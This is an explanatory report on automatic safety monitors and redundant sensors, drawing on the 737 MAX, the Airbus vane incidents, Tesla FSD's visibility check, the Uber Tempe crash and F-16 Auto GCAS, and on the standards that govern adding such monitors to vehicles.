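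On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack vane on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators traced the error to a repair shop's miscalibration. MCAS, the automated flight-control software, pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. The pilots got no alert that the vanes disagreed because the airline had not bought the optional angle-of-attack gauge. The following March, the left vane on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one showed about 15. The crash killed 157 people. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false reading, while American and French investigators thought a bird had probably hit the vane.

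The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the MAX fly again in November 2020 with new software that compares readings from both vanes. If they differ by too much (5.5 degrees, according to Boeing), MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle gets too high, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The disagreement alert now works on every aircraft.

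The two angle-of-attack vanes' readings differed by about 21 degrees in the first crash and 60 in the second, so even a simple comparison would have prevented MCAS from activating on both flights. The comparison can't show which vane is wrong, but that matters little here because pilots can fly the MAX safely without MCAS.

European regulators also wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data. Boeing's solution is software that calculates the angle from other measurements. This could be better than a third vane, which ice or a bird could jam, provided the calculation doesn't use data from the vanes it is meant to check. A US law of December 2022 made the system compulsory but tied the deadlines to the certification of the largest model, the MAX 10. New aircraft must have the system starting one year after that certification, and existing aircraft within three years. At the end of 2025 the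 MAX 10 was still uncertified, so neither period had begun. Boeing expected approval in 2026.

The 2016 revision of MCAS is the part of this case most relevant to add-on functions. Boeing removed one of the system's two inputs and quadrupled its authority, but left its hazard rating unchanged. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing the revision, and that key FAA engineers didn't know about it. A new analysis that traced every effect of one stuck vane into the cockpit would have had a good chance of exposing the danger.

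### XL Airways Germany flight 888T: the right sensor loses the vote

The Airbus A320's flight control computers use three vanes to keep the pilots from raising the nose far enough to stall. The computers compare the three readings and discard one that deviates from the other two.

This arrangement can handle the failure of any single vane, but on 27 November 2008 two failed in the same way during a check flight near Perpignan, France, at the end of the aircraft's lease. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft with water without covering the vanes, contrary to the recommended procedure. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that water had got inside the two vanes and frozen during the flight, leaving both stuck at almost the same angle.

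The angle of attack changes little in cruise, so the two frozen vanes and the working one gave similar readings at first. When the aircraft slowed down, the working vane turned as it should, and its reading no longer matched the other two. The computers discarded it, and the protection kept using an angle measured at least half an hour earlier.

The pilots improvised a test to demonstrate that protection at about 3,000 feet, although the programme called for a far greater height. They let the speed fall and waited for the computers to intervene. By the time the stall warning sounded, the automatic trim had set the tail to hold the nose high. When the crew applied full power, the nose pitched up sharply and they lost control. The BEA named the improvised test and the blocked vanes as joint causes. On an ordinary flight, the loss of the protection might have gone unnoticed.

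The BEA made recommendations on check flights and crew training, among other things, and asked regulators to re-examine what happens when several vanes jam. The voting remained vulnerable, and in November 2014 two vanes froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao. This time the protection activated when it should not have. The angle that triggers it decreases as an aircraft flies faster, so a frozen reading that was harmless at low speed eventually crossed the limit. The computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. Regulators then required an emergency procedure, more ice-resistant vanes, and flight control software that better detects blocked vanes, including several at once.

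Voting among sensors works only if they fail in different ways. The three vanes on the A320 worked on the same principle and were exposed to the same spray of water, so a fourth vane would have helped only if the water had not reached it.

### Qantas flight 72: spikes that arrived at the wrong moment

The Airbus A330 had a more elaborate check, and Airbus had designed it in from the beginning. It also has three vanes, each with its own air data unit, which processes the reading and passes it to the flight control computers. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report of 2011, the computers handled the readings like this:

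1. They compared vanes 1 and 2 with the middle value of all three.
2. If both were close to it, the computers used the average of vanes 1 and 2. These sit on opposite sides of the fuselage, so averaging cancels the effect of air flowing in from one side.
3. If either strayed too far, they held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
4. If it was still astray after one second, they ignored that air data unit for the rest of the flight.
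5. Otherwise, once the 1.2 seconds were over, they went back to the current average.

Step 3 removes a brief false spike, and step 4 deals with a lasting fault. The weak point is the return to normal at step 5. If the first spike lasts less than one second and another is present when the 1.2 seconds end, the false reading goes straight into the average.

On 7 October 2008, at 37,000 feet off Western Australia, one of an airliner's air data units began sending bursts of false data without marking them as invalid. Its angle-of-attack readings spiked to 50.6 degrees when the true figure was about 2, apparently because the unit had sent altitude data under the wrong label. The average of 50.6 and 2 is about 26 degrees, which would be a deep stall, and the computers put the nose down sharply. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew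 were hurt. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

The flight computers have separate command and monitoring channels, but this did not help because both channels applied the same rule to the same data. The investigators never found out what made the air data unit malfunction, but they did find that Airbus's safety assessment had not considered several spikes in quick succession.

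Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty unit. When the same fault appeared on a different Qantas A330 that December, the crew used the procedure and landed without a dive. Airbus then redesigned the rule for handling angle of attack, and airlines installed the new software across the fleet.

Taking the middle of the three vane readings would have removed these spikes, since the middle of 50.6, 2 and 2 is 2. But when two vanes freeze together, the middle value is wrong. Each of the simple rules below handles some of the three faults and fails on another.

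| Rule | One vane reads too high (737 MAX) | Two vanes frozen at similar angles (A320) | Brief spikes from one unit (A330) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one sensor | Wrong if it is the faulty one | Wrong if it is a frozen one | Wrong if it is the faulty one |
| Compare two, switch off if they disagree | Switches off safely | Misses the fault if both are frozen | Switches off, and the function is lost |
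| Use the middle value of three | Right | Wrong | Right |

An independent estimate of the angle, calculated from speed, weight and motion, could in principle have exposed all three faults. But the estimate would have its own errors, and someone would have to decide how large a disagreement should count as a fault.

### Tesla: a check in place of a sensor

Tesla did the opposite and removed sensors. It began dropping radar in mid-2021 and short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022, leaving only cameras. FSD, which Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving, steers and brakes using the cameras while a human driver supervises. Without radar, the car had no second long-range sensor to check the cameras against, so it needed a way to tell from the camera images alone whether the cameras still had a clear view.

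Tesla built a "degradation detection system" to detect when visibility has become too poor and warn the driver in time, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in which FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

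NHTSA's focus has shifted from the system's driving to its self-check. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened the case in October 2024, described the problem as a failure of the system's controls to react appropriately to poor visibility. When NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, the alleged defect was the system's failure to detect its degraded state and warn the driver. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, with six more incidents under review.

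The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to the regulator on 27 June 2024 and began work on an improved check the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the improved version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla how many images it used to train, validate and test two versions of a "Vision Failsafe", and how many of those images showed fog, glare or dust. These questions make sense only if this check is itself a learned classifier. If so, it shares the driving software's cameras and may share its blind spots.

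The letter also covers false alarms. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA is asking for the studies behind that decision. The agency also asks what Tesla did to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether this made the software miss more real hazards.

Tesla defends removing the radar by arguing that two sensors can be worse than one. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told the editor of Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, that cameras had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) also quotes him as conceding that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", though he said no such radar existed when Tesla made the decision.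 Electrek, which is strongly critical of Tesla, disputes that last claim.

Musk's argument applies to ordinary driving, when the cameras work. It has some merit there, because radar sometimes detects nonexistent objects and a system can rely on it too heavily. But glare and dust can blind cameras while barely affecting radar, and a second kind of sensor is most useful as a check in those conditions. It is unknown whether the radar Tesla removed would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

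According to NHTSA, Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" method of reading the cameras eliminates the degradation from glare. Even if that is right, the method would not help with fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens.

NHTSA has asked Tesla about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. Electrek takes the title as a sign that Tesla knew radar would catch what the cameras missed, but the document's contents aren't public, and a title alone is very weak evidence. Tesla asked for more time to supply the related material, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave it until 23 September to answer that request and seven others. In August the case was still an open engineering analysis, the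 last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall, and the agency had not found a defect.

This case has a limited resemblance to MCAS. In both, a manufacturer removed one of the signals that an automatic function had relied on, so the remaining signals had to be trustworthy by themselves. Engineers usually reopen a hazard analysis when they add a part, and these two cases suggest that they should also reopen it when they remove one.

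### The failures that never became accidents

Investigators start from a failure, so their reports cannot show how often the same check worked. The Australian investigators came closest to showing this. They knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340, in which the flaw in the spike filter had caused a dive. That is an excellent record, but it doesn't give the filter's coverage, because nobody counted the false readings the filter had removed.

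For Tesla, even the number of failures is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles could mean that the check nearly always works or that it seldom does, depending on how often FSD encountered blinding conditions and how often the driver intervened first. The July letter asks for the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses needed to tell which is true.

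Tesla's *Article 39*, offered as evidence for European approval, reports that FSD is as safe as manual driving or safer on various measures, including collision rates. Its fleet-wide comparisons separate collisions by road type, date, and whether FSD or a human was driving, but not by visibility. A weakness confined to fog and low sun could therefore go unnoticed in the average.

Two other Tesla investigations, both closed in 2026, show how much an assessment of risk can change when it accounts for total uses or the severity of harm. One concerned Smart Summon, which brings a parked car to its owner with nobody at the wheel. Electrek reports 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, out of millions of uses, and almost all the crashes did only minor damage. Tesla had sent out updates to improve the detection of blocked cameras, including in rain and snow, according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into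 Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*. This is encouraging for software checks on cameras, although a car moving slowly across a car park has far more time to detect a dirty lens than a car on a motorway has to detect sun glare.

The other investigation was about cars that braked for no apparent reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars from 2021 and 2022, or roughly one for every 27 cars, and no crashes.

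## Who has authority when the monitor and the main system disagree

A monitor that can apply the brakes may do so needlessly. The Tesla complaints suggest that needless braking rarely causes a crash, but it makes engineers reluctant to give a monitor full control of the brakes. In the delivery van, the planner and the monitor may also send different commands to the same brakes, so the designers have to decide in advance which command takes priority.

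One simple rule is to apply the harder of the two braking commands. The planner then can't cancel the monitor's alarms, whether they are correct or false. The rule also ignores steering. Suppose the planner is swerving around a lorry when the monitor brakes at 7 m/s². Braking and steering share the tyres' grip, so on a road that allows 9 m/s² in total, √(9² − 7²) ≈ 5.7 m/s² is left for steering. The vehicle could no longer make a swerve that needs 7 m/s², which it could have made without the braking.

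Giving the planner a veto over the monitor avoids this but could repeat the A340's problem, where a computer ignored a correct fuel alarm. Asking the planner for a new path before overriding it helps only if there is time.

### Why most alarms are false

On the earlier figures for the van, its AI creates one hazard in every 12 million checks, and the monitor detects 95% of hazards and raises a false alarm in one check in a million. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

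P(hazard | alarm) = P(alarm | hazard) × P(hazard) / P(alarm)

= (0.95 / 12,000,000) / (0.95 / 12,000,000 + 1 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.07

This monitor is 950,000 times as likely to raise an alarm when there is a hazard as when there isn't, but only about one alarm in 14 is real because hazards are so rare. Detecting every hazard would raise that share only to one in 13, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 44%.

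This doesn't mean the van should ignore its monitor. Obeying every alarm prevents 95 crashes per million kilometres and causes the 1.2 rear-end crashes estimated earlier. But if the developers improved the AI until it created only one hazard per million kilometres, without changing the monitor, the monitor would prevent 0.95 crashes and still cause 1.2.

Designers can filter out some false alarms by waiting to see whether a detection persists, but the wait has to end while there is still time to act safely. At 50 km/h, the van's monitor has to act when an obstacle is 21 metres away. If it waited one second from that point, the van would be 3 metres from the obstacle by the time the brakes took effect, and would hit it at about 44 km/h. The monitor would have to start waiting at about 35 metres, where more objects would set it off.

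### The crash in Tempe

Uber's self-driving division built a one-second wait into its test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary, but Uber had cut the crew from two to one the previous autumn.

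The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. After each switch, it disregarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross a road away from a crosswalk.

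The software placed the woman fully in the car's path, with no way to steer around her, only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back its braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

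### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During the one-second wait, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator was expected to take over. The operator got no alert when the wait began. After the wait, the car braked up to its limits only if this would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it slowed gradually rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

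Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would set off extreme manoeuvres. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* had already recorded Uber's wish to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". The concern had some basis, since other vehicles had hit Uber's self-driving test cars from behind 25 times over the previous 18 months, although the investigators don't say how often needless braking was the cause.

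But the rule could not work for an obstacle that did not move, because a car that already has to brake at more than 7 m/s² to stop in time will have to brake even harder a second later. The software would brake hard after the wait only if the situation had changed or its first assessment had been wrong, so in a real emergency of this kind the car depended on its operator.

Removing the wait alone might not have saved the woman. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from her when the emergency began. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 63 to about 50 km/h. A large part of the problem was the limit on how quickly braking could build up, which meant that reaching 7 m/s² took 1.4 seconds. If Uber had allowed braking to build up at 20 m/s³, as it later did, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h.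 The best chance to avoid the crash came earlier, during the four seconds when the software had detected her but predicted the wrong path.

### Why Volvo's own brakes did not intervene

The XC90 came with a collision-avoidance system called City Safety, which can warn the driver and brake for pedestrians and cyclists. It was active when a human drove the car but switched off automatically when Uber's software took over. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to do this.

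The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons why the companies considered the systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so the systems were likely to misinterpret each other's signals. Volvo's brake module also had no way to assign priority if City Safety and Uber's software both sent it braking commands.

Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and crossing angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

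These results are probably too favourable. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results ignore the radar interference that was one reason for switching City Safety off. The system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 69 km/h, and the car was going slightly faster. City Safety could reduce the car's speed by at most 45 km/h for a pedestrian, which is hard to reconcile with impact speeds below 16 km/h. Still, a warning 2.5 seconds before the impact would have been far more useful to the operator than one 0.2 seconds before it.

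The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection by deactivating Volvo's functions without fully replacing them.

### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with City Safety's warnings and emergency braking active while its own software drove. It had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority when both commanded braking. Priority depends on the circumstances, but the NTSB doesn't give the rule.

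Uber also removed the one-second wait in stages, testing the effect as it went. Its cars could now brake in an emergency even when braking would only soften the impact, and the braking could build up four times as fast. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

When Uber replayed the crash with its new software, the car identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is weak evidence about other crashes, since the developers already knew what had gone wrong in this one.

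Uber reported no increase in hard braking caused by false emergencies. That suggests the wait had been less necessary than Uber thought, but the company was now testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 40 km/h, down from a previous maximum of 72 km/h.

### A fighter that pulls up by itself

The US Air Force also added an automatic safety function to an aircraft that had not been designed for it, the F-16, and got a much better result. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious after a hard turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over in such cases, so the main system it monitors is the human pilot.

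Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, describes how the system works:

1. It uses the aircraft's position and motion to predict the path of a recovery. After a short delay, the aircraft would roll until its wings were level, pull up at five times the force of gravity and climb.
2. It searches a digital terrain map along that path and takes the highest point in each band of distance.
3. It allows for errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted path.
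4. If the recovery would still clear the ground comfortably, it leaves the pilot alone. At the last moment when a recovery will work, the autopilot takes over, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot.

Auto GCAS uses the same switching condition as the van, except that the aircraft climbs instead of stopping. It waits while the aircraft can still recover, whereas Uber's car started waiting when the braking it needed was already beyond its limits.

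The system's designers ranked three goals. First, it must do no harm, so it may act only if the action is reasonably certain not to make things worse. Second, it must not impede the pilot's mission, and third, it must prevent collisions.

This order makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off. If false alarms led them to fly with it off half the time, a system that could prevent 98% of these crashes would prevent only about 49%. A system that prevented 80% and stayed on all the time would save more lives.

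### How late is late enough

The developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at their own limit of comfort to find out when they would regard a recovery as premature. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) use the term "nuisance budget" for the resulting time between the point at which pilots no longer object to a recovery and the last point at which it can still clear the ground.

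Earlier systems had used height. But an aircraft diving at 200 metres a second loses 300 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 10 metres a second loses 15. A fixed height would be much too low for the dive or needlessly high for the gentle descent.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to earn their trust in the system. Their trust also grew because the system's recovery resembled the one pilots learn in training, and because two arrows on the display moved together as the recovery approached. These pilots had unusual experience with the system, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary pilots leave it on.

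Earlier systems that only gave warnings had not solved the problem. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. Uber's alert had a similar weakness because it required a distracted operator to understand the situation and act within 0.2 seconds.

Pilots insisted on having final authority, and the test team at first let them override the recovery at any time. According to NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, the team changed its mind after tests in which even a slight override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum altitude. The system in service still has an override, so a confused pilot may be able to stop a necessary recovery, but a pilot can also stop a mistaken one.

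### Fitting it to existing aircraft

By 2009, engineers had spent 22 years developing automatic collision avoidance on a research F-16. They then tested a version meant for service. Under Skoog's plan, the team first checked that the F-16's existing systems still worked after changes to its flight controls and avionics. The team added the collision-avoidance functions in stages, tested for unwanted activations, and later repeated the checks on existing systems. Over smooth terrain, the first recoveries had to leave at least four seconds to spare, and later ones could leave as little as 1.5.

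The test aircraft made more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. A participant reported no nuisance activations on the final low-level flight. That is encouraging, but one flight doesn't give a false alarm rate for everyday service. Engineers later adjusted the predicted paths and altitude margins to increase protection and reduce unwanted recoveries, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

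Doby (2014) reports in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* that the Air Force began installing the system in autumn 2014 as part of a new version of the F-16's flight software. More than 600 F-16s received the system, which needed no additional sensors.

The latest published count is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave this figure when announcing that Israel's F-16s would also get the ground-collision avoidance system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. These counts leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent, and a few of the pilots might have recovered by themselves.

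### Five differences

| | Uber's test car at the time of the crash | F-16 with Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | City Safety had none while Uber's software drove | The system takes over for the recovery, and the pilot can override it |
| Access to the controls | The brake module could not rank two braking commands | The system acts through the aircraft's own flight controls |
| Timing | Uber's software waited one second after detecting an emergency | The system acts at the last moment when a recovery will work |
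| False alarms | Uber held back braking and relied on the operator | Developers measured what pilots would tolerate and set the timing to match |
| Testing as one system | Uber ran its software with City Safety active only after the crash | The Air Force tested the system and the aircraft together before the retrofit |

Late addition alone cannot explain these differences, since both vehicles received a major system that their original designers had not planned for. In Tempe, the monitor was part of the original car and the driving software was added later. Uber and Volvo removed both obstacles to using City Safety within nine months of the crash. They could probably have done so before the crash, so poor integration explains more of what happened in Tempe than late addition does.

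But these obstacles arose partly because the systems were combined late. A company designing a self-driving car from scratch could have chosen radars that didn't interfere with each other and a brake module that could rank commands. Uber had to adapt a car designed for a human driver. Adding Auto GCAS to the F-16 also took the Air Force years of development and required changes to the aircraft's software. Auto GCAS is therefore a poor example of a monitor that leaves its host almost untouched, but it does show that a monitor added late can work well when its developers are free to change the host and have time to test the result.

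The F-16's monitor also has an easier problem. The ground doesn't move and its shape is on a map, so the main uncertainty is whether the pilot will pull up. A car's monitor has to detect a pedestrian, predict where she will go, and allow for what the AI will do. An equally careful retrofit to the van could still produce far more false alarms.

Even with the ground as the only obstacle, the method needs adjusting to each type of aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) examines a version NASA designed and tuned for light aircraft. This version prevented 98.5% of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated situations. But on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened unnecessarily in over 30%, especially near airports, where pilots fly towards the ground on purpose.

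If one flight in 100,000 were about to hit the ground, this version would interfere needlessly with about 30,000 flights for each one it saved. Some of the false activations came from errors in recorded altitudes, and others from practice landings. Hook and colleagues concluded that the system needed more tuning. Similarly, a van company that bought a proven braking monitor would have to test it on its own routes, including every narrow street and loading bay where its vans normally drive close to obstacles.

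## What standards and laws require when a monitor or sensor is added

A company that adds a monitor or a radar to its vans may need a regulator's approval as well as good test results. US railway law has a separate set of requirements for safety systems added on top of existing signals. European product law and US medical device rules make later changes easier for manufacturers who planned for them before the first approval. Few of these rules specify how much testing a change requires, and most leave the manufacturer to work out what the change affects and produce the evidence.

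### Splitting a safety requirement in a car

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, grades safety requirements from ASIL A, the least demanding, to ASIL D. Below A is QM, which means ordinary quality management. Under the 2018 edition, a team can split one requirement between two elements and develop at least one of them less rigorously. A level D requirement can become:

- one element at C and one at A
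- two elements at B
- one element at D and one at QM

The last option suits an add-on monitor. The van's braking monitor would meet level D, and the AI would need only ordinary quality management for that requirement. When one of the two elements is a safety mechanism, the standard recommends giving it the higher level because it is usually smaller and simpler. Sha makes a similar argument for Simplex.

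The split has two main conditions. Each element must satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the team must show that the two are sufficiently independent by looking for causes that could disable both. Two copies of the same software would not normally be independent enough. The split does not change the target for random hardware failures, which at level D is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

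A perception monitor cannot easily satisfy the requirement alone. The lidar monitor from Perception Simplex would fail a requirement that the van must not hit pedestrians, because its guarantee excludes anyone moving towards the van. It could satisfy a narrower requirement about stationary obstacles at least 0.75 metres high, but the AI would then have to meet the rest of the pedestrian requirement without a monitor.

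ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. If a network misses a pedestrian while all its hardware and software work as designed, the case falls under ISO 21448, which has no ASILs to split. A team can therefore have a valid split under ISO 26262 and still lack evidence that its monitor catches the AI's most worrying mistakes.

### A monitor built for an unknown vehicle

ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop a part, called a "safety element out of context", without knowing which vehicle will use it. The supplier writes down assumptions about the vehicle, and the vehicle's manufacturer later checks whether they hold.

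A supplier of braking monitors might assume that the brakes respond within 0.3 seconds. If the van's brakes take 0.5 seconds, the distance in the switching condition grows from 21 to 25 metres at 50 km/h, because the van travels further during the longer delay and the planner might be accelerating it. The van's engineers would have to change the monitor's setting or fit faster brakes before they could rely on the supplier's safety evidence.

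The standard requires an impact analysis for a late change. The team decides whether the product is new, modified, or existing but used in a new environment, then identifies which requirements, analyses and tests it must redo. Adding the radar clearly modifies the van. Retraining the AI leaves the monitor's code unchanged but changes what the monitor has to catch, so a careful team would also reassess the evidence for the monitor. A less careful team could record the monitor as unchanged, and the standard sets no minimum driving distance that would expose the mistake.

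ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs. It covers architectural measures such as redundancy and monitoring alongside the choice of AI technology, the data and the safety analysis, as well as safety activities after release. It thus favours planning the monitor with the AI, but it doesn't forbid adding one later or prescribe an architecture.

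### The UN regulation on automated driving

A self-driving delivery van would come under UN Regulation No. 185 in countries that apply it. The UN's vehicle forum approved the regulation in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but it was not yet in force in early December. A notice dated 30 July gave the participating countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The secretary of the UN working party behind it told AFP that he expected it to enter into force that month (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

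A co-chair of the drafting group described the regulation as relying less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring and reporting in service. The description appears in a session report reproduced in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

This approach leaves the architecture open. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a parallel set of rules for countries, such as the United States, that don't use the UN's approval system. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June proposal on how manufacturers should describe the system's response to failures. That response might involve fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems or switching off automated functions. A separate lidar monitor and a fully integrated design could both fit that description.

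The rules for late changes are less settled. Regulation No. 156 already requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects anything the authorities have approved, and to go back to the approval authority if it does. But an update to a driving network could affect almost everything the van does, and regulators are still discussing how much change should trigger which requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the topics for the next phase of work include "system updates and thresholds" and end-to-end AI. The group responsible is due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

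Two papers from October 2026 give very different answers. In one, the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and change control, so that authorities would not have to re-approve each model update. This would suit a company that retrains its AI every few weeks. But in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, a car with a monitor became slightly less safe after its AI driver improved. A well-run company could miss such a problem if it tested the AI and the monitor separately, so an audit would have to check that the company tests them together.

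A British paper examined whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle, which could spare authorities from assessing the same system again for every model that uses it. The paper also lists problems that a separately sold monitor would share: some requirements are hard to divide, the supplier may withhold information, and legal responsibility can be unclear. It suggests validating the system in actual vehicles, much as ISO 26262 requires a manufacturer to check a supplier's assumptions.

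Monitoring in service could catch some of what testing misses, especially if it counts near misses as well as crashes. The European Commission reported a test of two warning measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832 (guessing would score 0.5). A van company could compare such measures before and after an update, but neither would register a pedestrian whom the van's sensors had missed.

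The United States doesn't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if one proves unsafe. Countries in the parallel agreement are expected to start bringing the global rules into national law, but they can decline and give their reasons (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). NHTSA is separately updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. Adding a monitor to a van in the United States therefore needs no federal approval by itself, as long as the van still meets existing safety standards.

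### Overlays on the railway

American railways have a much more specific rule. Positive train control (PTC) is a monitor that brakes automatically to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, and movements into work zones or through switches left in the wrong position. Many railways added it to lines that already had signals, dispatchers and train drivers, and the law requires different evidence depending on how a railway adds it.

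In railway engineering, a "vital" system is one built on strict fail-safe principles. eCFR's *Part 236*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, gives these categories as they stood in June 2026:

| Category | What it is | What the railway must show, besides reliable operation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-vital overlay | Added to the existing way of running trains, without meeting the rule's design principles for safety | At least an 80% cut in the risk of the accidents PTC can prevent, and no loss of safety with any later modification |
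| Vital overlay | Added to the existing way of running trains, or installed on new track, and built to those principles | Documents proving that the system as built follows the principles. The risk assessment may be shorter |
| Stand-alone | Replaces or substantially changes the existing signalling or way of running trains, or serves track without signals | A high degree of confidence that it adds no new hazard without a remedy, and a detailed study of direct and indirect effects |
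| Mixed | Combines these features | The railway and the regulator agree on how to structure the case |

These categories make engineering sense because if an overlay fails to act, the signals and the driver remain, and the line is roughly as safe as it was before. A stand-alone system removes some of that protection, so its designers have to account for everything the old arrangement did.

The 80% threshold applies after "all effects of the change" are taken into account, so accidents the overlay causes are subtracted from those it prevents. The delivery van's monitor would pass a similar test. It prevents 95 of 100 accidents per million kilometres and causes 1.2 rear-end crashes, leaving 6.2 accidents. That is a reduction of about 94% if all the accidents are equally serious. The monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation would fail in default traffic at every stage of training, because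 its coverage never exceeded 76%, even before subtracting the harm from false alarms.

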